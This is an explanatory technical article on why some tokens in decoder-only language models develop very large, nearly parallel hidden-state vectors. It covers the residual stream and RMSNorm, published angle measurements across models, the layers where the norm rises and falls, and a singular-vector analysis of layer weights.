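# The shared direction of high-norm tokens in large language models

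## High-norm tokens and the parts of a language model that produce them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that every layer revises. In most decoder-only models, which read from left to right and predict the next token, a few of these vectors, most notably the first token's, become far longer than the rest in the middle layers. Within one model, the long vectors point in nearly the same direction. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports a mean angle of 3.12 degrees between pairs of them, across texts, layers and positions, in LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023.

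### Hidden states and the residual stream

LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a stack of 32 layers. An embedding table first gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector that represents one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Each number in it is an activation, and each of the 4,096 places in the list is a channel, or coordinate. A layer consists of an attention block, which carries information from token to token, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state. If $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$, and $F_i$ is what the block computes, then

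$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j)).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. If a block in layer 2 adds a very large number, that number is therefore still present in layer 20, unless a block in between adds a large number of the opposite sign.

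RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalization, rescales the input to each block:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\odot w.$$

Here $\lVert h\rVert$ is the vector's Euclidean length, $d$ is the number of channels, $w$ is a learned list of scale factors, and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. Without $w$, the function rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ (64 in LLaMA2-7B) and keeps its direction. Multiplying a hidden state by a thousand therefore doesn't change the output. The factors in $w$ can change the vector's direction because they scale some channels more than others. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters little for high-norm tokens, because a few channels already account for almost all of their length and the scaling mostly amplifies those channels.

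In this arrangement, which engineers call "pre-norm", the model normalizes each block's input but not the stream itself. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that the next block's computation in such a model depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its length. Length still affects later computation, because it determines how far later updates can turn the vector. An update of length 5 can turn a vector of length 3.5 to any direction, but it can turn a vector of length 930 by at most about 0.3 degrees.

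### Attention and the feed-forward block

In an attention block, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, which are linear functions of its normalized hidden state. The block compares a token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, producing a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the block uses those weights to sum the tokens' value vectors. Decoder-only models use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

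The first token, whatever word or symbol it is, can therefore attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is always exactly one, so the attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix. Later tokens cannot affect it, so by construction the same first token has the same hidden states in every text. Experiments show that different first tokens, and some later tokens, also end up with nearly the same direction. Shi and colleagues chose Alibaba's Qwen3-4B because it puts no special start symbol before the text. With a fixed start symbol, the first vector would be trivially constant.

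The feed-forward block of most current models has a gate:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each map the normalized hidden state $x$ to an intermediate vector, typically three or four times as long as $x$. The block applies SiLU to the output of $W_{\text{gate}}$, leaving large positive entries almost unchanged and sending large negative ones to nearly zero. It then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product back to the channels of the residual stream. Where both factors are large, their product is very large, so this block is unusually capable of producing extreme outputs.

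### Angles, singular vectors and eigenvectors

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, $\cos\theta = u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. An angle of 3.12 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9985, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of a right angle. But hidden states are not random directions, and a few dominant channels can raise the cosine between ordinary tokens.

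Two further notions describe what a matrix does to a direction. Take

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\10&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $U$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,10)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$. Among inputs of length 1, $(1,0)$ produces the longest output, which has length 10. The input $(1,0)$ is therefore the leading right singular vector of $U$, the output's direction $(0,1)$ is the leading left singular vector, and 10 is the leading singular value. The input and output directions can be unrelated, and here they are at right angles. An eigenvector is a nonzero input whose output lies on the same line as the input. For example, $D$ turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,-1)$, so $(0,1)$ is an eigenvector of $D$ with eigenvalue −1.

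If one layer adds the output of $U$ to its input, as in a residual stream, the state $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,10)$ and $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,11)$. The angle between them falls from 45 degrees to less than 5, and both now have a length above 10. The state $(0,1)$, which has no component along $(1,0)$, becomes $(1,1)$ and stays short. If a later layer adds the output of $D$, the two long states shrink to $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$.

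High-norm tokens form and disappear in much the same way. An early feed-forward block turns input along one direction, the trigger direction, into a very large output along another, and a late block cancels that output. The output direction is close to the high-norm direction, which Wang and colleagues define as the average of a model's high-norm tokens. However, a real feed-forward block is not a matrix, and the toy example doesn't show how well a matrix can approximate one.

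### Rise, plateau and fall

Wang and colleagues found that the feed-forward block of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B raises the average norm of initial tokens from 3.49 to 932.25, a factor of about 270. Layers 3 to 30 change the resulting vectors only slightly. Layer 31 then adds a vector of similar length in roughly the opposite direction, which brings the norm back down.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "rise-plateau-fall" pattern in several Llama and Qwen models. It calls the blocks at the two ends step-up and step-down blocks. Other papers call them explosion and decay layers, or call the one at the start a Massive Emergence Layer ("ME Layer"). During the plateau, the values that blocks add to the affected channels are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the values already there. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024)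 traces the jump in Llama-3-8B one step further back, to the intermediate vector inside the feed-forward block, where the extreme values first appear, before $W_{\text{down}}$ writes them to the residual stream.

The stream itself carries the vector forward. This is clear from the formula and has also been tested directly. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without the residual connections, the additions that make up the stream, extreme activations still emerge in early layers but largely fail to propagate. The networks tested are small, and one is a GPT trained on Shakespeare.

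Researchers number these layers in three ways. Wang and colleagues number the embedding as layer 0 and the first proper layer as layer 1, so the jump in LLaMA2-7B is in layer 2. Programmers usually count the proper layers from zero and call the same layer 1. In their 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, 64 in all for this model, and put the jump in block 4. All three labels refer to the same feed-forward block. In general, layer $n$ counted from one is layer $n-1$ counted from zero; its attention block is block $2n-1$ and its feed-forward block is block $2n$.

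This can be checked against a published list of weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies single entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ in early layers that help produce the extreme activations, and Apple has published their coordinates in several models, counting layers from zero. The entry for LLaMA2-7B is in layer 1 and writes to channel 2533, and the entry for LLaMA2-13B is in layer 3 and writes to channel 4743. Researchers who count from one find the extreme values in the same two channels, starting at layers 2 and 4 respectively. Papers on this subject usually count from one, so a layer number given without comment can be assumed to follow that convention.

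Converted to that count, the blocks that Sun and colleagues list in 2026 are these:

| Model | Layers | Norm rises in | Norm falls in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 (feed-forward) | 31 (feed-forward) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 (feed-forward) | 39 (feed-forward), 40 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 (feed-forward) | 27 (feed-forward), 28 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 (feed-forward) | 45, 46, 47 (feed-forward), 48 (attention) |
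| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 (feed-forward) | 35, 36 (feed-forward) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 (feed-forward) | 40 (attention) |

The norm always rises in feed-forward blocks in the first fifth of the network, usually in just one, while its fall may take several blocks and involve attention. Much larger models also fit this pattern. Oh and colleagues place the origin of the rise in layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and in layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B.

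### Single coordinates, whole vectors and attention

Much of the literature looks at individual numbers in the hidden state. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic description of the unusually large ones in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In one middle-layer example from LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3, and the median was 0.2. In this model, massive activations occur only in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the initial token and the first full stop or line break. In other models they occur in different channels, and in some they occur only at the initial token.

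The four magnitudes form two pairs with nearly the same ratio, 1.69 and 1.68, as expected for two tokens whose vectors differ in length but share a direction. A vector whose only nonzero coordinates are 802 and 477.3 has length 933, almost exactly the average norm that Wang and colleagues give for initial tokens. The pairing is an inference from the arithmetic, but it agrees with the 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues, which reports that across models the massive channels of a token rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios.

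A result about one massive activation need not hold for the whole vector. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model and examined the token with the largest activations, which was not always the first token. Zeroing the largest channel of that token's vector reduced the vector's overall size by only about 5 percent, because many other channels were also large.

The term "attention sink", by contrast, describes the attention that a token receives. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define a sink as a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention while carrying little information. In LLaMA and similar models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 percent of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Sinks and high-norm tokens are very often the same tokens in trained models, but the two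 properties are separate, since models with a changed normalization can have strong sinks without massive activations.

### From outlier dimensions to a shared direction

The first reports focused more on channels than on particular tokens. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed that BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, has a few channels with abnormal normalization weights in the same position throughout the network. In the base version these were channels 308 and 381. Setting 48 weights in those two channels to zero raised the model's loss, its prediction error, from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing the same number of weights in random channels raised it to 2.31. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that one to five "rogue dimensions" can dominate cosine similarity in BERT, GPT-2 and related models.

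The outliers reported in these papers are only partly the same phenomenon as high-norm tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormal values in their outlier channels at up to 95 percent of tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a handful. BERT also normalizes the output of every layer, so a large norm cannot build up across layers as it does in a pre-norm model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues looked for outlier features in the established sense, meaning channels that are large at many tokens and in many layers. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a channel where massive activations occur.

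The idea of a shared direction came from image models. Large vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, also produce very long vectors for some patches, often in areas with little content such as plain background. Earlier work on one such model, DINOv2, had linked the direction of these vectors to the leading left singular vector of a matrix approximation of the model's layers. Wang and colleagues applied the analysis to language models in 2025 and found several differences. The norm grows gradually from layer to layer in DINOv2 but jumps at one layer in language models. The affected patches in DINOv2 are scattered over the image, while in language models the initial token is the one that most reliably has a high norm. The direction changes with depth in DINOv2 but stays the same in language models until the high norm disappears.

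## Measurements of the angle between high-norm tokens

Wang and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, running eight models on 1,000 randomly chosen rows of WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each model, they took the hidden states of all tokens at all layers, kept those whose norm exceeded a threshold, and averaged the angles between all pairs of the remaining states. They chose each threshold by eye from plots of token norms. For LLaMA2-7B they used 500, which lies between the average norms of ordinary tokens (46.88) and initial tokens (932.25) after the step-up layer.

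| Model | Norm threshold | Mean pairwise angle | Cosine of that angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,000 | 1.00° | 0.9998 |
| GPT2-medium | 3,000 | 1.49° | 0.9997 |
| MPT-7B | 1,500 | 2.81° | 0.9988 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 500 | 3.12° | 0.9985 |
| Falcon2-11B | 3,000 | 4.11° | 0.9974 |
| Vicuna1.5-7B | 400 | 4.15° | 0.9974 |
| Phi3-medium | 2,500 | 5.31° | 0.9957 |
| Pythia-160M | 200 | 8.01° | 0.9902 |

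The eight models differ in age, size and design. GPT2-medium dates from 2019 and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 2024, and sizes range from 160 million parameters to 14 billion (Phi3-medium). Seven of the models come from separate training runs. The eighth, Vicuna1.5-7B, is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA2-7B, so the eight cases are not fully independent.

Random vectors would almost never form angles this small. The angle between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions averages 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ radians, or 0.9 degrees for the 4,096 channels of LLaMA2-7B and 2.1 degrees for the 768 channels of Pythia-160M. Even Pythia-160M's angle of 8.01 degrees is almost 40 standard deviations below the average. However, random vectors are a weak baseline for hidden states. The angle between ordinary tokens of the same model would be a better one, but the table does not include it.

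### A large constant plus ordinary content

An angle of 3 degrees may suggest that high-norm tokens are copies of one vector and carry no information about the text. That doesn't follow, as an idealized example shows. Suppose that every high-norm token is the sum of a constant vector $c$, the same for all of them, and a content vector $x_i$ of its own. Let all the content vectors have length $r$, and let them be perpendicular to $c$ and to each other. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$,

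$$\cos\theta=\frac{(c+x_i)\cdot(c+x_j)}{\lVert c+x_i\rVert\,\lVert c+x_j\rVert}=\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+r^2}.$$

If the constant has a length of 932, like an initial token in LLaMA2-7B, and the content has a length of 47, like an ordinary token at the same layer, the cosine is 0.9975 and the angle is 4.1 degrees, even though the two content vectors are at right angles to each other. Two tokens could therefore differ in content as much as two unrelated words and still be nearly as parallel as the high-norm tokens that Wang and colleagues measured.

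Under the same assumptions, the formula also gives the length of the content from the angle. For LLaMA2-7B, an angle of 3.12 degrees corresponds to content about 3.9 percent as long as the constant, or a length of 36. The content is 1.2 percent as long as the constant for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 9.9 percent for Pythia-160M. The difference between 36 and the 47 for ordinary tokens is not evidence that high-norm tokens carry less content. Ordinary tokens also share a component, and a component shared by all tokens does not add to the angle between them.

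In this picture, the angle depends on how large the constant grows relative to the content. The extremes of the table fit this, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has the highest threshold and the smallest angle, and Pythia-160M has the lowest threshold and the largest angle. The models in between follow the pattern only loosely. GPT2-medium and Falcon2-11B have the same threshold, but their angles differ by a factor of almost three. Phi3-medium may be a special case because its norm rises in more than one layer, and a vector measured partway through the rise could point in a slightly different direction from the final one. A smaller angle in the table may only mean that a model's high-norm tokens are longer relative to their content, not that their direction is more strictly fixed.

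Later blocks receive very little of that content. Leaving aside its learned scale factors, RMSNorm shrinks the whole vector from length 933 to 64, and the content shrinks with it from 47 to about 3. In an ordinary token, the content would fill the whole 64, so normalization weakens the differences between high-norm tokens about twentyfold in this example. Sun and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, describe normalization as largely erasing these differences, but a twentyfold reduction still leaves some of them. The content also keeps its original length in the residual stream, so if a late block subtracts the constant accurately, the remaining vector has an ordinary size and still depends on the token.

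### Different texts

The averages in the table combine pairs of high-norm tokens that differ in text, layer and position. The evidence that the direction is constant is stronger across some of these differences than across others.

The first token's hidden states depend only on that token, so two rows that begin with the same token have identical first-token vectors at every layer, whatever follows. This must happen often in WikiText2, where article and section titles are enclosed in equals signs and form their own rows. Such pairs lower the average angle without providing evidence that different tokens share a direction. A special start symbol before every row would make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues probably did not use one with LLaMA2-7B, since their plots show a high norm for "The" at the start of a sentence, and an ordinary word in second position does not have a high norm in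 this model. The informative pairs are those with different first tokens and those that include later high-norm tokens, such as the first full stop, which can attend to the words before it.

Shi and colleagues examined the first token alone in Qwen3-4B, which has no start symbol. Their inputs came from several kinds of task, including commonsense questions, mathematics, logical reasoning and open-ended continuation, and ranged from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The first token's norm jumped at layer 7 for every input. From there through the middle layers, the first-token vectors of different inputs had nearly the same direction, and the pattern of values across channels stayed similar from layer to layer. The last two layers behaved differently, with massive activations arising again in the first token, and Shi and colleagues do not explain why. They plotted the similarities without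 giving numbers, so their result is hard to compare with the angles in the table.

Only the first token of each input matters here, so the effective sample size is the number of different first tokens. The paper describes only "several different inputs". The experiment does show that the direction in Qwen3-4B is not simply the result of a fixed start symbol.

The most telling comparison between different tokens comes from Sun and colleagues' 2026 paper, which measured the cosine similarity among high-norm tokens in LLaMA2-7B immediately before and after the step-up block. The vectors pointed in varied directions before the block, but their cosine similarities approached 1.0 after it. A general tendency of hidden states to resemble one another cannot explain this alignment, because the same tokens were not aligned one feed-forward block earlier. This result supplies much of what the table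 lacks, though only for one model.

### Different layers

The small average angles mainly reflect comparisons between different tokens, rather than between each token and itself at neighbouring layers, where the residual stream leaves a large vector almost unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, the high norm lasts from the output of layer 2 to the output of layer 30, which makes 29 hidden states per token. If each of 1,000 rows held one high-norm token, there would be 29,000 states and about 420 million pairs. Only 0.1 percent of these pairs would compare a token with itself, while about 96 percent would compare different tokens at different layers.

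The average angle between high-norm tokens limits how much their shared direction can drift through the network. If the direction shifted by 20 degrees halfway through, about half of all pairs would span the shift and the average would be around 10 degrees or more, but the measured average is 3.12 degrees.

However, the 29 layers do not confirm the result independently, because each layer starts from the previous layer's vector and the middle blocks add comparatively little to it. Layers 3 to 30 contain 56 blocks. If each block made an update of length 5, it could turn a vector of length 930 by at most about 0.3 degrees. Together, the 56 updates would turn the vector by about 2 degrees if they pointed in unrelated directions, and by about 17 degrees if they all pointed the same way. A nearly constant direction is therefore expected once the vector is that long. The measurement also shows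 that the later updates do not accumulate in one new direction.

In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh (2025) directly tested whether the first token's direction stays constant across layers. They wanted to save computation by skipping tokens that a layer would hardly change. They fed several models 101 tokens from the WikiText2 test set, leaving out line breaks because these can also become attention sinks. They compared the first token's vector at each layer with its vector at every other layer, and did the same for an ordinary token at position 50.

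In Mistral-7B, the first token's vectors at any two layers after layer 2 had a cosine similarity close to 1. The token at position 50 had similar vectors in neighbouring layers, but the differences accumulated, and by the last layer its vector had low similarity to the one just after layer 2. Both tokens pass through the same residual stream, so the stream alone does not keep a direction constant. The greater length of the first token's vectors is the most plausible reason for the difference. Shin and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, much larger than any model in the table. The first token's vectors depend on that token alone, and a single text gives only one first token per model, so the experiment measures similarity across layers but not across texts.

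### The direction after normalization

Llama-2-13B gave a less uniform result in the same experiment. The layers after layer 4, its step-up layer, fell into groups. The first token's cosine similarity was close to 1 within a group but only about 0.8 between groups. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, several times larger than any angle in the table.

The two kinds of measurement use different vectors, which probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues used the hidden states in the residual stream. Shin and colleagues used the input to the attention block, after RMSNorm and its learned scale factors, which differ from layer to layer. They also separately compared normalized vectors with and without the scale factors. For ordinary tokens the cosine exceeded 0.95, so scaling hardly changed their direction. For sink tokens it was around 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

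This qualifies the argument by Shi and colleagues that the scale factors matter little for high-norm tokens, since scaling can evidently turn these vectors a long way. The argument still holds if scaling turns every high-norm token at a given layer in the same way, because the tokens then stay parallel to each other, but this is not guaranteed. The idealized tokens described earlier had a constant of 932 and content of 47. If a layer's scale factors were a hypothetical ten times smaller in the few massive channels than in all others, the constant would have a relative length of 93 against content of 47, and the angle between two tokens would grow from 4 degrees to 37. An angle measured in the residual stream therefore need not be the angle between the vectors that an attention block receives.

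Shin and colleagues also concluded that the other tokens gradually turn towards the first token. Their cosine similarity to it fell sharply right after the step-up layer, as expected when the first token suddenly acquires a new direction. It then tended to rise from layer to layer, even though the first token's own vector barely moved. Their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. Other tokens may therefore also have a component along the high-norm direction, even if it dominates only the high-norm tokens.

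### Different positions

High-norm tokens at later positions are harder to assess from a pooled average. Wang and colleagues observed that the initial token has a high norm in all the decoder-only models they plotted except the Mistral family, but that later tokens, such as the full stop, have a high norm in only some models. Where only the initial token has a high norm, there is no second position to compare it with.

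Where later tokens do pass the threshold, how much can be learned from the average angle depends on their share of the sample. If they make up half of the selected states in LLaMA2-7B, half of all pairs join an initial token to a later one. These mixed pairs can average at most 6.2 degrees, because a larger value would push the overall mean above 3.12 degrees even if all other angles were zero. If later tokens make up only a tenth of the states, mixed pairs are 18 percent of the total and could average as much as 17 degrees. The average is published without this share, so it limits how large the difference between positions can be but does not measure it.

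Two further observations make it unlikely that initial and later high-norm tokens differ much in direction in LLaMA2-7B. In the example that Sun, Chen and colleagues published in 2024, the massive activations had almost the same ratio to each other at the first token as at a later delimiter. In the 2026 measurement, cosines approached 1.0 between high-norm tokens, a class that in this model includes delimiters as well as first tokens. The same early feed-forward block also enlarges both kinds of token, which is a reason to expect their directions to agree. Measuring separate angles for pairs of initial tokens, pairs of later tokens and mixed pairs would test this more directly and would need no new method.

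### What the threshold selects

The small average angles show that all, or nearly all, hidden states in LLaMA2-7B with a norm above 500 point in about the same direction. Selecting vectors by length does not explain this alignment, because a long vector in any other direction would also have passed the threshold.

The threshold makes the tokens look somewhat more closely aligned than they would without a cut-off. In the idealized example, two tokens with a total length of exactly 500 and content of 47 are 7.6 degrees apart, compared with 19 degrees at a length of 200. If a model has tokens in this intermediate range, they may have a strong component along the high-norm direction and still fall outside the sample. The table therefore describes only the fully developed cases and does not show whether there is a gradual transition between ordinary and high-norm tokens. One could test this by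 repeating the calculation at several thresholds and plotting the angle against the norm.

Choosing the threshold by eye is a smaller problem. In LLaMA2-7B, initial tokens have an average norm of 932 and ordinary tokens 47, so many thresholds would select nearly the same tokens. The choice could matter more in a model with a narrower gap. Pythia-160M has the lowest threshold in the table, 200, and also the widest angle.

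### Comparisons between models

The shared direction is specific to a model and its fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues computed this direction from the weights of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which have the same number of channels, and found that the two directions were nearly 90 degrees apart. The directions for fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B stayed close to that of the original model.

The right angle between the high-norm tokens of separately trained models is unsurprising. Massive activations occur in channels 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, while Sun and colleagues found them in channels 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B. Two vectors that have almost all of their length in different channels have an inner product close to zero. Channel numbers have no meaning outside a model, because renumbering the channels and reordering the weights to match gives a model that computes exactly the same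 function. A right angle between two models therefore shows only that training placed the large values in different channels, not that their high-norm tokens work differently.

### Encoders and image models

Wang and colleagues' plots show no high-norm tokens in BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT, which read text in both directions, so there is no angle to measure. Wang and colleagues take this as one sign that causal attention helps produce high-norm tokens. They had found that training data, positional encoding, feed-forward block design and model size made little difference to whether such tokens appear.

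The comparison with BERT supports this only weakly, because BERT differs from LLaMA in normalization as well as in attention. DINOv2, the image model in which the same researchers first studied the phenomenon, is a better test. It normalizes the input to each block as LLaMA does, but its attention is not causal, because its patches can all attend to each other. It still has high-norm tokens, so they can arise without causal attention, though causal attention may explain why the first token is the one affected in language models.

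Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, measured angles in the last layer of DINOv2 on 500 photographs from ImageNet. The high-norm patches had an average norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for the others. Within one image, pairs of high-norm patches were 3.1 degrees apart on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for pairs drawn from all patches. The table for language models has no such baseline. The researchers also averaged the high-norm patches of each image, and the angle between these averages was 5.5 degrees.

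They concluded that these patches contain essentially no information about the image, although earlier work had found image-wide information in them. The angles alone do not support so strong a conclusion. Averaging over an image removes most of what is specific to single patches, so the 5.5 degrees between averages must come largely from differences between the images. By the formula for a constant plus content, an angle of 5.5 degrees between vectors of length 434 allows for an image-specific part about 29 long, which is half the length of an ordinary patch's whole vector. This part is large enough to carry information about the image, though the model may not use it.

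In DINOv2, high-norm tokens share a direction within each layer. Patches with clearly excessive norms appear only after layer 15 of 40, and the 2024 paper computes a separate average direction for each layer from there on. Later work on language models by the same researchers states that the direction in DINOv2 varies across layers, but gives no angle for the variation. This difference from language models is plausible because the norm in DINOv2 grows over many layers, each of which can turn the vector. In language models, the vector reaches nearly its full length in one layer and is hard to turn afterwards.

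### The conflicting results on Mistral

Mistral-7B is the one decoder-only model on which the published results disagree. Wang and colleagues found no high norm among its initial tokens. They suggested that the cause was its sliding-window attention, which lets a token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. Shi and colleagues list a jump in norm at layer 2 of Mistral-7B-v0.1. Shin and colleagues found that an attention sink forms at the same layer and that the first token's direction hardly changes afterwards. They measured direction, not length, but a very long vector would produce this constant direction.

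The sliding window cannot directly affect this result. It is 4,096 tokens wide in Mistral-7B, and the sentence in Wang and colleagues' plots has only about ten tokens. Within the window, the model's attention is the same as ordinary causal attention, and the first token attends only to itself with or without a window. The window could matter only if it changed what the model learned in training, but then the other two groups should also have found no jump.

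A difference in the input is a more likely explanation. Mistral's standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, places a start symbol before the text unless the user turns this off. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the initial token is the word "The", which suggests that their input had no start symbol. The other two groups may have kept the standard setting, so that their inputs did include one. If Mistral-7B gives the start symbol a high norm but not an ordinary word in first place, all three results would be correct. Mistral-7B would then be a different kind of exception, a model that has high-norm tokens but does not give a token a high norm just for being first. Running the model on the same sentence with and without the start symbol would show whether this explanation is right.

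## Linear analysis of the weights: singular vectors and eigenvectors

Wang and colleagues calculated the high-norm direction from a model's weights, without running the model on any text. They replaced each layer with a single matrix and found the output direction that the matrix stretches most. They called it the layer's singular defect direction, a name from their earlier work on DINOv2.

The idea came from the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvector. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same square matrix turns it towards that eigenvector from almost any starting direction, and the vector grows without limit if the eigenvalue exceeds 1. In 2024, Wang and colleagues saw both effects in DINOv2, whose long vectors pointed the same way in different images. As a first check, they capped the singular values of all the model's linear layers, and the long vectors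 became less pronounced. The comparison fits language models less well, because their vectors reach nearly full length in one layer instead of growing through repeated multiplication. But a single multiplication can produce both effects if the matrix stretches one direction far more than all others.

### From a layer to a matrix

Three operations in a layer are nonlinear: the softmax in attention, the division by length in RMSNorm, and the gate in the feed-forward block. The approximation treats each differently.

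Wang and colleagues remove the softmax by assuming that the input is a single token, which reduces the attention block to multiplication by fixed matrices. This assumption is an approximation in DINOv2, where every patch attends to every other, but it is exact for the initial token of a decoder-only model, which can attend only to itself. For later high-norm tokens, such as the first full stop, it is still an approximation. Wang and colleagues justify it with a separate test in which these tokens reached high norms without any attention.

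The matrix for the attention block is $A = A_2A_1A_0$. $A_0$ has the learned scale factors of RMSNorm on its diagonal, $A_1$ computes the value vector, and $A_2$ maps it back to the residual stream. Llama 3 models use the same value weights for several attention heads, so their $A_1$ contains repeated copies of those weights. The approximation leaves out RMSNorm's division by length.

In the 2024 procedure, the researchers approximated the feed-forward block with a matrix. They drew 100,000 random inputs $x$, computed the gated product $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)$ for each, and used least squares to find the matrix $F_1$ that best reproduced the results. The scale factors $F_0$ apply before $F_1$ and $F_2 = W_{\text{down}}$ applies after it, so the approximation of the whole block is $F = F_2F_1F_0$.

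The attention block turns $x$ into $x + Ax$, and the feed-forward block then adds $F(x+Ax)$. Together they give

$$\mathrm{Layer}(x)\approx x + Ax + Fx + FAx = (I+R)x,\qquad R = A+F+FA.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, and $R$ represents everything the layer adds to it. The term $FA$ is the feed-forward block applied to the attention block's output. The predicted direction is the leading left singular vector of $L = I+R$.

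### Predicted and measured directions

In LLaMA2-7B, the prediction was close to the measured high-norm direction at exactly the two layers where the norm changes abruptly. The table also includes values that 최 (2026), in *The Low-Dimensional Structure of Outliers in LLMs*, took from the paper's plots for a seminar at Sogang University.

| Layer of LLaMA2-7B | Angle from high-norm direction to leading left singular vector of $L$ | Angle to nearest eigenvector of $R$ | Sign of that eigenvalue |
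|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (norm rises) | 6.05° | 11.33° | positive |
| 31 (norm falls) | 2.93° | 2.86° | negative |
| Most other layers | about 90° | above 70° | |

The angles are too small to be due to chance. The closest of 32 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 88 degrees away. For the eigenvectors, a fairer comparison is the closest of 4,096 random directions, which would be about 87 degrees away. The two singular vectors are also within 9 degrees of each other, although they come from separate sets of weights 29 layers apart.

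Comparing the predictions with the spread of the tokens themselves is a stricter test. If high-norm tokens are 3.12 degrees apart on average and deviate from their common direction independently, a typical token is about 2.2 degrees from the average. The prediction from layer 31 is nearly that close, while the one from layer 2 is almost three times as far away, even though layer 2 creates the direction. This may be because the approximation of the gate can introduce a different error at each layer.

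Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on twelve more models from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Phi3 and Qwen2 families. Small angles again occurred at the step-up or step-down layers. Phi3-medium, whose norm rises and falls in several layers, had small angles at several of them. The twelve include only about six separately trained models, because many are fine-tuned versions of one another. All have gated feed-forward blocks. The researchers had also measured high-norm tokens in four models with ungated blocks (GPT2-medium, Pythia-160M, MPT-7B and Falcon2-11B). The plots omit these four, although the method needs only a different fit for them.

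The 2024 work obtained its best predictions for DINOv2 by multiplying the matrices of all layers up to a given one and taking the leading left singular vector of the product. Wang and colleagues advise against this for language models because it can misrepresent what the middle layers contribute. If layer 2 produces the direction and the next 28 layers barely change it, the product will still predict it well at each of those layers.

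### Why one large singular value aligns the outputs

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels of response. Each has an input direction $v_k$, an output direction $u_k$ and a gain $\sigma_k$:

$$Lx = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x)\,u_k = \sigma_1(v_1\cdot x)\,u_1 + e(x).$$

The number $v_1\cdot x$ is the projection of the input onto the trigger direction. All other terms make up $e(x)$, which depends only on the rest of the input. When $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the other gains, any input with a sizeable projection gives an output close to the line through $u_1$.

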